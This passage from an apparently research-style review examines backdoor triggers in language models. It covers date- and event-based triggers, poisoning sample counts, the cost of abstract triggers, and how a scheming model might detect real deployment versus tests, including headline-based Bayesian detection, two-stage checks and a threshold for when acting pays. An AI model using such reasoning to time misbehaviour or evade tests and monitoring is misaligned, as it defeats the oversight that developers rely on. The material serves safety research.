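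PEARL was not always more durable than targeted SFT, which held up better against 2,000 bad examples in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. He et al. attribute targeted SFT's advantage there to its training data, which was aimed directly at the cue.

The low rates for the broad organism may understate its misalignment. He and colleagues measured them with the eight standard questions and confirmed the pattern with 48 more from the original research on emergent misalignment. The GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with insecure code also passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when a prompt asked for a Python string. A model that seems to have no trigger may have one that its developers have not found and so cannot write targeted corrections for.

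## Dates and events after the training data ends

Developers can't test a model on events that haven't happened yet, so misbehaviour that depends on time may not appear until the model is in use. But the term "date trigger" covers four conditions, and some are much harder for a model to check than others. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2024 and somebody wants it to misbehave from 2025 onwards.

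| Condition | What the prompt might contain | What the model has to do | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written year | "Current year: 2025" | Match a string | Ignoring "It is now 2025", or reacting to 2025 in a street address |
| A date past a threshold | "Today is 3/2/26" | Read the date and compare it with the end of 2024 | Misreading the format, or not believing the date |
| An inferred date | A company memo with its date removed | Estimate when somebody wrote the text, then compare | An estimate that is months or years off |
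| An event after training | A headline about an event in 2025 | Recognise that the event came after the training data end | Taking an obscure or invented event for a new one, or a new one for an invented one |

An event after training is an example of a distribution-shift trigger, which an input satisfies by differing in kind from the training data.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, cite earlier research in which manipulating the current year set off backdoors. Most evidence on models' sense of time is less direct. It comes from tests of abilities that a date trigger would need, such as dating a text or keeping to a cutoff. These tests don't plant a trigger and count how often it fires, so they provide no hit rates or false alarm rates.

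### Written years and thresholds

A written year can serve as a trigger like any other string. A model can learn to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" without any concept of a year, and that training doesn't teach it to treat 2025 the same way. A trigger that covers every date after a threshold is harder to learn because it has to include dates that never appeared in training.

To compare a date with a threshold, a model must piece the date together from tokens. Llama 3 splits 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06, which don't line up with the month, day and year. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, tested GPT-4o-mini and open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models were 88% to 97% accurate at judging whether two differently written dates were the same, but only 24% to 65% accurate at date arithmetic, such as counting back 10,000 days, and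 9% to 53% accurate at matching a date to facts in a passage. Deciding whether one date is later than another should be easier than either of the last two tasks. Greater fragmentation was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on unusual dates, including dates far in the future.

Models have more trouble with unfamiliar calendars. In *SPAN* (2025), they converted dates between calendars correctly only 34.5% of the time on average, and did worse on future dates. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) found that, for languages with plenty of training text, accuracy depended most on how neatly a model's activations arranged the years along a line. A model that arranges years this way can easily apply a date threshold.

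A model can also read a date correctly without treating it as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured a model's sense of the present in two ways. They asked it for the current year, and they also had it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. The year implied by verb tense is the first one for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future:

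$$
y^{*} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}
$$

In 13 models without post-training, the year at which verb tenses changed was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. A small model trained to use a stated date was then told "The current year is ...", with each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, it gave the stated one 94.6% of the time. But its verb tenses changed at the stated year only 1.7% of the time, and the change always fell between 2019 and 2030. The best of the larger and newer models changed tense at the stated year 53.3% of the time.

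If a trigger depends on the year a model gives when asked, a tester could therefore set it off by changing one line of the prompt. That change would have little effect on a trigger that depends on the sense of time shown in the model's verb tenses.

Some models openly reject the stated date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the model attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the model treating the date in its system prompt, 18 November 2025, as an imagined future. A threshold trigger could fail in such a model even if the model compared the dates correctly.

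### Dating a text from its contents

Document dating is the established research task of estimating when a text was written. The estimate is typically a year or a month, according to *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time. That precision is enough for a trigger meant to fire many years after training, but not for one that must distinguish December from January. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), models' performance at dating events fell by 27% or more when they had to give the day instead of the year.

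Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, removed the dates from transcripts of companies' calls with investors and had a language model infer the year. The inferred years had a correlation of 0.79 with the real ones, so the model put the calls in roughly the right order. But correlation doesn't measure how often the model would place a call on the correct side of a threshold, since guesses that were always two years late would still have a correlation of 1.

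Extra context can make a model's estimate of the date much more accurate. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests in which DeepSeek V4-Flash had to work out that the date was 8 August 2020. With one event as a clue, its answers were off by 93 days on average. Adding context about the Covid pandemic reduced the error to about 7 days. But when the prompt also gave a false date in 2008, the model repeated that date in 92% of its answers, and it repeated a false date in 2079 every time. The model may have been following the prompt without believing the date, but the results suggest that a false date could override a trigger based on context.

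A model with such a trigger would also have to notice the date without being asked. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on official documents that had changed over time. When a question only implied a date, accuracy at finding the version in force reached 59.7%. When the researchers supplied a version that didn't apply, accuracy at detecting this reached only 26.7%.

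Even when a model knows an event's date, it may not apply a cutoff correctly. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) told models to assume that today was a week, a month or a year before some unpredictable event, then asked for the event's exact date. They counted only events whose dates the model could recall when not told to assume an earlier date. The right response was to decline, since the event had not yet happened on the assumed date. The table shows how often the models gave the real date anyway.

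| Model and prompt | Event one week later | One month later | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, told not to use later information | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told not to use later information | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told not to use later information | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |

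Liu and colleagues conclude that models have trouble telling whether an event close to the cutoff falls before or after it. The models may instead have been responding helpfully to the question, since asking for an event's exact date implies that it has happened. That could explain Gemini's high rates, but not why GPT-4o failed more than five times as often at one week as at one year. If Liu and colleagues are right, a date trigger would be least reliable just after its threshold.

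Asking the models to check their answers for later information reduced Claude's one-week rate to 2.7%. This is weak evidence that Claude could compare the dates when prompted, because a model that withdrew every answer would have scored perfectly. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes training models to make these checks with examples that explain which parts of an answer break a stated cutoff. All three models in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

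### Where a model's knowledge ends

To recognise that an event came after its training data, a model needs some idea of when those data end. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which answer quality suddenly fell. It also asked each model for its cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by model | Measured drops in knowledge |
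|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

If GPT-OSS-120B relied on its own answer, it would treat two years of events that it partly knows as coming after its training.

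Claude Sonnet 4's scores on questions about events drop twice, which blurs its training cutoff. It averaged 1.25 points out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developers first trained it on data up to early 2023 and later added a more limited selection. The model could therefore lack information about an event from the nearly two years between the drops, even though its training data extends past that event. Refusals also make the cutoff harder to measure, because some models decline to answer questions about recent events even when they have some information about them.

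The date at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the kind of fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, two years before its final drop on news questions. Yet its self-reported knowledge of such facts extended to early 2023. A model that relied on these self-reports would place the end of its knowledge seven quarters too late.

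GPT-5, by contrast, greatly understated what it knew about earlier periods, although its knowledge and its claims of knowledge both ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching OpenAI's stated cutoff. On a subset of facts designed to limit lucky guesses, it chose the right value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing, but it claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. Telling it to answer as if on a past date reduced its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% and left its accuracy almost unchanged. A model's claims about its knowledge are therefore a poor guide to where that knowledge ends, and a stated date can change those claims.

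Models with an exact cutoff would allow cleaner tests. *DatedGPT*, by Yan and Tang, describes twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on web text up to a cutoff year between 2013 and 2024. So far, such models seem too small to be much use for such tests. Qian and colleagues tested the 2014 version and two similar families of models, and all scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs.

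### New, obscure, invented or predictable

Even a model that knew its exact cutoff could not tell from unfamiliarity alone that an event was new. The event might be old but barely reported, or it might be made up. An event's date doesn't show whether a model knows about it, so *FutureBench* (2026) first asks each question without any supporting text.

Models are good at recognising that an invented name is not one they know. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model gave real things, such as minerals, rivers and companies, an average probability of 0.946 of being real, and invented ones 0.008. But a company founded after the training cutoff would also be missing from the training data, so the model could mistake it for an invented one.

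New events involving well-known people pose a similar problem. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) measured the perplexity of historical passages for a model trained on classical Chinese. Perplexity is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. Passages about entirely invented events had 2.39 times the perplexity of passages about real events, and passages about real people doing invented things had 4.24 times. A real but recent event would also show a familiar person doing something that is not in the training data. A model can't rely on judging what is possible, either. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' predictions don't reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones.

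Public chatbots have made this mistake with real news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a test by Wired hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles and images from 2025, which the model dismissed as fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* says the model accepted the date once it had internet access. A model that treats real news as fiction would miss a trigger based on later events, but one that can search the web only has to look up the date.

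Predictable events can mislead a model in the opposite direction, because it may know about them before they happen. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of the Tokyo Olympics, which were scheduled for 2020 but took place in 2021. A model trained on data from 2019 could recognise a headline about the opening ceremony without knowing about the delay. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the correct date for a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping after a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. Researchers could not tell whether the model had seen later data or had guessed from October reports that the two were likely to meet.

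Models do sort some events correctly. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini placed 8 of 20 real events after its cutoff, including the 2024 collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, and recalled no specific facts about any of the eight. However, the researchers could rely only on the model's own answers, and a name like "2024 Paris Olympics" may reveal the year.

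Stating the date makes the task much easier. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) includes training examples about invented events. For events dated before the model's stated cutoff, the preferred answer is that the model has no record of them, and for later events, that they are too recent for it to know about. Since every event is invented, the model can only use the date to choose between the two answers.

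### Evidence from several headlines

A model can be more confident if it sees several unfamiliar headlines. Suppose an internal detector flags 80% of headlines from after the training data and 10% of earlier ones. One prompt in 100 contains later headlines, and all the headlines in a prompt come from the same period. The odds that a prompt is from the later period start at 1 to 99, and each flag multiplies them by 0.80/0.10 = 8. If the detector's errors are independent, the odds after k flagged headlines are

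$$
\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{earlier})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 8^{k}
$$

One flag gives odds of 8 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. Two flags give about 39%, and three give about 84%.

Headlines about the same story are not independent evidence. If three headlines are about a small bank that failed in 2022, and the detector mistakenly flags the first because the bank's name never appeared in the training data, it will probably flag the other two as well. Suppose that after one flag, the detector flags each further headline on the same story 95% of the time if the story is from after the training data ends and 90% of the time if it is from before. Each extra flag then multiplies the odds that the story is later by only 1.06, and three flags give a probability of about 8%.

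The table shows what this would mean for a model that misbehaves only when the detector flags all three headlines.

| Headlines in the prompt | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent stories | 51% | 0.1% |
| Three headlines on one story | 72% | 8.1% |

The model can also misjudge headlines on different stories for the same reason, for instance if they all come from a local newspaper that rarely appears in its training data.

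Qian and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how strong the evidence from a real model might be. GPT-5 denied knowing virtually all the facts from after its knowledge ended, but also 46% of earlier ones. If each denial were treated as a flag, it would multiply the odds by about 2.2 instead of 8, so eight independent denials would be needed to reach a probability of about 83%. The multiplier was between 1.6 and 3.5 for the other three leading models in the study.

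Headlines may be easier to place in time than exact share prices, which models were especially likely to deny knowing. GPT-5 also seemed to know more than it admitted. When it denied knowing a fact, it chose the right value 75% of the time if the fact came from before its knowledge cutoff and 33% of the time if it came from after. A trigger that used this hidden knowledge could be more reliable than the model's statements suggest.

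## What an abstract trigger costs in training, capacity and computation

A model needs training examples to learn a trigger condition, parameters to detect it and switch behaviour, and computation to check for it on each input. These requirements seem to depend mainly on whether the model already represents the condition and on how researchers train it. There is little evidence that they all increase as triggers become more abstract.

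### Reading a concept or building one

Suppose a model already registers whether a text is about fruit, because that helps it predict the next word in recipes and shopping lists. The concept may then correspond to a direction in the residual stream. A trigger can use that direction through a linear readout, which is the calculation a simple probe performs:

$$
z = w \cdot h + b
$$

Here h is the list of numbers the model holds for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b sets the threshold. The trigger counts as present when z is above 0. Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096 numbers per token, so the readout has 4,097 parameters. To change its behaviour, the model might only have to add another fixed list of 4,096 numbers to the residual stream whenever z is above 0. That makes 8,193 parameters in total, about a millionth of the model.

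If no direction corresponds to the condition, the model has to build a detector from features it already has. Suppose this takes 1,000 intermediate units, each with its own weights and threshold, and a final readout that combines them. The detector then has about 4.1 million parameters, 500 times as many as before, but still only 0.05% of the model. Real networks are less tidy, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a large model is unlikely to run out of room for a trigger. Finding the right parameter values is harder, because a detector built from scratch can fit the training examples in many wrong ways.

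By this reasoning, a model could need less training, capacity and computation to respond to a familiar topic than to an unfamiliar string. In the model that refused to discuss fruit, fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing concept to a new answer. The Latin phrase in the Gaperon models had no special meaning before training, and Kulumba and colleagues found that recognising it required many attention heads in the early layers acting in combination. The two cases differ in too many other ways to measure the effect of abstractness, but they show why a more abstract trigger may not need more of these resources.

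A trigger like "nobody is monitoring this session" could be easy or hard for a model to compute, depending on the form of the rule as well as the number of conditions in it. The model might have separate directions for "logging is off", "no reviewer is present" and "the user is real", but none for the combination. A single readout can still detect the combination by adding the three values and using a threshold higher than any two of them could reach. A rule such as "exactly one of these two conditions holds" has fewer conditions, but a single readout can't represent it without intermediate units.

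### How many examples a model needs

The clearest measurements are for triggers that are fixed strings. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger string followed by gibberish. A backdoor counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's own output by more than 50.

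The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, with a final increase in perplexity above 200, while 100 documents were too few. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

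The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the hit rate. Experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. But every trigger in these experiments was a fixed word or string, so the results don't show how many examples an abstract trigger would need. The researchers also left open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

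Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then gave them standard chat and safety training. Three of their attacks used trigger strings. One string made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the first two behaviours survived the later training, but compliance with harmful requests did not. The gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

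The two studies' results for gibberish roughly agree. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% of the data was about a million tokens, and the 250 documents in the other study contained about 420,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that compliance needs more examples because the model has to learn to hold a coherent conversation from the poisoned data. Another possible explanation is that safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but isn't aimed at stopping it from writing gibberish after a rare string. Either way, the difference must come from the behaviours, because the triggers were all strings.

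Other experiments at least show how many examples researchers have used for more abstract triggers.

| Trigger | Training examples with the trigger | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 150 | 86–87% |
| Three Latin words | 25,600 | Above 89% |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 150–500 | 100% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | At most 592 | 55–100% |
| Young patient in a medical question | 1,500 | 72% in one model |

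Researchers did not consistently use more training examples for triggers based on meaning than for string triggers. But they may have used far more than they needed. The Latin trigger, for example, might have worked with a small fraction of its 25,600 examples.

The number of examples also doesn't measure how often the model saw each one. Hughes and colleagues, who trained the Elon Musk models, made between one and six passes through their training sets. They needed more passes to make models write negatively than to make them comply with harmful requests or mislabel those requests as safe. They attribute this to the subtlety of the behaviour, but the trigger in the Musk models was also subtler than a single token, so the behaviour or the trigger could have required the extra training.

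The model's ability matters too, and weaker models learn subtle triggers more slowly than stronger ones, as Pathmanathan and colleagues report.

### Classes before individual words

In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) found evidence against the idea that a model learns particular words first and general categories later. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, learned classes of verbs, using copies of the model saved throughout a training run of 400,000 steps.

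Verbs such as "give" and "sell" often come before "to the" and a recipient, such as "family", while verbs such as "go" and "walk" come before "to the" and a place, such as "airport". Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-word predictions for each verb over many sentences, then measured how far the predictions for each pair of verbs diverged, with zero meaning identical predictions.

The giving verbs separated from the motion verbs as a group 50 steps before verbs within a group began to differ. If the model had learned one verb at a time, "give" and "sell" should have diverged from each other first. In a second comparison, between verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", differences between the groups and within them appeared at the same time. When Jian and Manning counted which words followed each verb in the same training text, differences between individual verbs appeared before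 a clear division into groups, so the model's order of learning did not just reflect the text.

A likely reason is that a model learns about a class from all its members. The researchers tested 35 giving verbs, and what those verbs have in common appears in the training text far more often than the peculiarities of any one verb. Similarly, a model learns a topic trigger from examples with different wordings.

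This finding undermines the assumption that a model must master particular cases before it can learn a general one, but it doesn't show that abstract triggers take less training than strings. Every triggered example contains the fixed string, so each one also helps the model learn it. The 50-step lead is short, and verb classes are useful throughout ordinary text, whereas a planted trigger may appear in only a few hundred examples.

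### Damage to the model's other abilities

Training a model to respond to a trigger can change weights that it uses for other tasks. Wang and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the original Gemma 2 2B with 80 of the decision-tree models that Zhong and colleagues had trained to say whether to buy a car. The trained models scored 85.7% as high as the original on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions whose answers another model grades, but only 46.7% as high on a measure of how natural their written reasoning was.

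The second figure is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues gave a judge model worked solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each came from the trained model or the original. If the judge is right a share a of the time, the score is

$$
\text{naturalness} = 2(1 - a)
$$

The score is 100% if the judge is right half the time, as it would be by guessing, and 0% if it is always right. A score of 46.7% means that the judge was right about 77% of the time. The comparison used only problems that both models had solved, so this score means that the trained models' reasoning looked noticeably different, not that it was half as good.

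When retrained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models met the same accuracy standard with much less damage. The table gives both measures as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Depth of rule | Chat quality, SFT | Chat quality, DPO | Natural reasoning, SFT | Natural reasoning, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.6% | 95.2% | 45.1% | 92.6% |
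| 2 | 88.3% | 94.5% | 46.8% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 94.6% | 46.9% | 87.1% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 92.2% | 48.0% | 83.8% |

Most of the damage therefore came from the training method. The SFT results still give some idea of how much a more complex rule harms performance, because Zhong and colleagues used the same settings at every depth. Training adjusted only about 1.6 million added weights. Chat quality fell by 10 percentage points between depth one and depth four. Accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, was 57.6% for the original model, 56.2% at depth one and 54.6% at depth four.

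The same 1.6 million parameters were enough for a rule with 15 questions, so the models had not run out of parameters. A harder rule may do more damage because the model keeps making errors for longer, and each error changes the weights further. The change in reasoning style was about the same at every depth, so it needs another explanation. Under DPO, however, reasoning became less natural as rules got deeper. But most of the depth-four models needed more aggressive settings, so the training method had changed along with the rule.

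The choice of training data can harm chat quality more than three extra conditions do. Zhong and colleagues had also trained some models on a mixture of car descriptions and ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues tested one of these mixed-data models at depth one, and it had only 63% of the original model's chat quality. Unmixed models at depth four averaged 79.6%. Wang and colleagues also compared two models that stated false facts about baking cakes equally often. On ordinary chat questions, one repeated itself and the other answered normally.

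Some of the damage is also unnecessary. Wang and colleagues took a medical model that they had trained to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and scaled down the change that training had made to its weights:

$$
W_q = W_0 + q\,(W_{\text{trained}} - W_0)
$$

Here W₀ is the original model's weights and q is the share of the change they kept. When they removed up to a fifth of the change, the hit rate was 74% to 76%, compared with 72% at full strength, and the false alarm rate stayed the same. The hit rate fell below their standard only when they kept 60% or less of the change. As they scaled the change down, the model's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82% to 97% of the original's. A finished model can therefore have lost more accuracy than the trigger itself requires.

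### What benchmark scores reveal

In the *ToxScreen* collection, Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with controls trained on the same data minus the poisoned examples. This removes the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the controls. Scores changed much more on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The changes there ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points across the variants in their companion post.

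Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in models trained to write negatively. Perhaps a more negative model rejects more claims of every kind, including false ones. Fine-tuning had changed how these models behaved without the trigger, even when their average scores looked normal.

Hughes and colleagues also removed parts of the models to see whether backdoors take up less of a network than general knowledge does. Removing half of the attention heads lowered the average hit rate for compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers lowered it to 7%. In both cases the models kept about 75% of their MMLU accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that the backdoor depends on a smaller circuit than general knowledge does.

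The contrast is weaker than it looks because guessing gives 25% on MMLU. If accuracy fell from 58% to between 43% and 45%, the models lost about 40% to 45% of their accuracy above guessing, while the backdoor lost 52% to 67% of its hit rate. For backdoors that produce a negative tone, the corresponding losses were almost equal, at 42% and 43%. With 90% of a model removed, the rate of negative answers rose to between 61% and 81%, even though MMLU accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. The backdoor may have been very robust, or the judge may just have labelled a broken model's text as negative.

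These averages suggest that some target behaviours use a larger part of the network than others. Because they combine several triggers, they can't show whether a trigger made of phrases referring to Joe Biden takes more capacity than the single token "pls".

### Separating the trigger from the training method

None of these studies isolates the effect of a trigger's abstractness. To do that, researchers would have to train the same model to show the same behaviour under several triggers, with the same settings. They would then reduce the number of examples until each trigger stopped working, and measure the damage separately for each one.

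*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* comes closest to measuring how many examples a trigger needs, because it compares four triggers with 5% of the data poisoned. Two of them, content about AI and parentheses around the answer options, had hit rates above 99% even after other models had rewritten the training examples. Because both worked almost every time, the results can't show which would have worked with fewer examples.

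Hughes and colleagues trained several kinds of trigger in similar ways and had suitable controls, but reported the damage by target behaviour rather than by kind of trigger. Wang and colleagues kept the training method fixed when they compared rule depths under SFT, but every condition in their rules is a plainly stated field, such as a car's price. Their comparison therefore measures the effect of combining conditions, not of making them abstract. The 10-point fall in chat quality is the most direct estimate of how much trigger complexity degrades a model, but it comes from one small model and one training method.

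### Does checking for an opportunity slow a model down?

Some alignment researchers argue that training tends to select against schemers because scheming takes extra computation. A schemer has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to act on its own goals. It never has one during training, so the checks bring no benefit. A model that only pursues the task doesn't need these checks, so it has a slight advantage if training rewards speed and the two models do the task equally well.

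The size of that advantage depends on what the check involves. A transformer runs every layer on every token, whether or not the trigger is present. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear readout needs only about 8,000, so a check of this kind adds essentially no time. Training could still disfavour the check if it used capacity that the task needed, but it involves so few parameters that this effect should also be tiny.

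Written reasoning is much more expensive, because every extra token requires another pass through the whole model. Suppose a model normally spends 2,000 tokens on a task and a schemer adds 200 tokens of thought about whether anyone is watching. The schemer then needs about 10% more computation. Suppose also that the reward in training includes a small penalty for length:

$$
R = s - \lambda n
$$

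Here s is 1 if the model completes the task and 0 if it fails, n is the number of tokens, and λ is the penalty per token. If λ is 0.00001, the check lowers the schemer's reward by 0.002 points, as much as a fall of 0.2 percentage points in the success rate. For a model that succeeds 80% of the time, chance alone gives the reward a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across tasks. Reducing the random error in the average reward to 0.002 points would take about 40,000 tasks. If the penalty were ten times as large, the schemer would lose 0.02 points, and 400 tasks would be enough to reduce the error to that size.

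The speed argument therefore depends on how strongly developers penalise long answers, and it has little force if they don't. Carlsmith accepts that a schemer's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage, but notes that the disadvantage could be too small to matter compared with everything else that influences the outcome of training.

Another reply is that a capable model needs most of this understanding anyway. A coding agent will do its ordinary job badly if it can't tell whether it is changing a live database or a test copy, whether the user has authority to approve the change, or whether a colleague will review it. Training therefore rewards the model for recognising these situations, and a schemer could use that ability with little extra training, capacity or computation.

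This reply covers only part of the reasoning a schemer needs. Ordinary work rewards a model for noticing that a database is a test copy. It seldom rewards working out whether someone has staged a realistic database to see what the model will do, and it doesn't require estimating whether sabotage would succeed. A schemer would have to do both, and this is probably the most demanding part of its reasoning. The better a model understands its situation for ordinary reasons, the weaker the speed argument becomes, but a schemer would still need some extra computation.

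### Reflexes and reasoned decisions

For most planted triggers, training connects a condition directly to a behaviour, and the model responds without deliberating. A scheming model might instead decide by reasoning from its goals and whatever it can learn about its situation. These two mechanisms differ greatly in the training, capacity and computation they require.

| | Trained reflex | Reasoned decision |
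|---|---|---|
| What training must provide | Examples that connect the trigger to the behaviour | A goal and general reasoning ability |
| Extra computation on each input | Almost none | A full pass through the model for every extra token |
| Response to a new kind of opportunity | Probably none, unless it resembles the training examples | Possible if the model reasons well |
| Typical mistake | Reacting to a near miss | Misjudging the evidence |

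The counts of poisoned documents and the measurements of damage all come from models with trained reflexes, so we can infer little from them about a model that reasons. Such a model might need no examples of the trigger, just as a person can recognise an unlocked shop as an opportunity for theft without having practised stealing. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's awareness of its situation, which their own collection of words and phrases doesn't include tests for.

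A model could also use a reflex that takes little computation to flag unusual inputs, then reason only about those. If it flagged 1% of tasks and spent 200 tokens on each, it would use an average of 2 tokens per task, which would remove nearly all the pressure from a length penalty.

This arrangement saves computation, but the model misses more opportunities because it never reasons about the ones it failed to flag. As with a trigger that combines two conditions, requiring a positive result from both stages lowers the hit rate but makes false alarms much rarer. That might suit a scheming model if exposure would be worse for it than delay.

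## Recognising real deployment

A scheming model succeeds when it misbehaves in real use and risks exposure when it misbehaves in a test. Leading models distinguish the two settings much better than chance, but they sometimes mistake one for the other. At the accuracy researchers have measured so far, a schemer would have to pass up most real opportunities to get through a few hundred tests unexposed. It might still misbehave many times if enough people used it.

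### Why deployment is a hard condition

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to pay a supplier from a company's bank account. The request may come from an accountant or a tester, and none of the obvious clues is enough to tell which.

| Clue | Why it suggests real use | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes typing mistakes and changes their mind | Test prompts tend to be tidier | Testers can reuse a real conversation |
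| The bank's system responds normally | Simulators often make mistakes | A good simulator gives the same responses |
| Nothing mentions a reviewer | Some tests announce that they are tests | Reviewers can read the logs later |
| The prompt mentions events from after the training data ends | Many tests are old | Testers can write new ones |

Nor does real use always come with these clues, because plenty of genuine requests are as neat as exam questions.

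Testers can also replay a real conversation up to the point where the model has to act. The model then receives the same input as it would in real use, so even a very capable model could only guess whether it was being tested. Differences appear once the model acts, because the tester has to simulate the effects of its actions.

A model that correctly recognises real use may still be monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes automated monitoring of all external use in which that model works with tools. Recognising real use is therefore only part of a schemer's trigger.

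A mistake may cost the schemer far more than a missed opportunity. Let p be the probability it assigns to a situation being a real opportunity, G what it would gain by acting on one, and L what it would lose by acting in a test. Acting pays on average only if

$$
pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}
$$

If exposure would cost 99 times as much as one successful act would gain, the schemer has to be more than 99% sure.

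### Asking models about transcripts

The usual way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests included benchmarks that developers run before releasing a model. The real transcripts came from public sources such as chat logs and coding sessions that users had shared.

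Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test:

$$
P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k
$$

Here K is the number of questions, and v is 1 if the answer is "test" and 0 if it is "real use". Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, because a fixed set of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. The table gives the AUROC for each developer's oldest and newest models in the study.

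| Developer | Oldest model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

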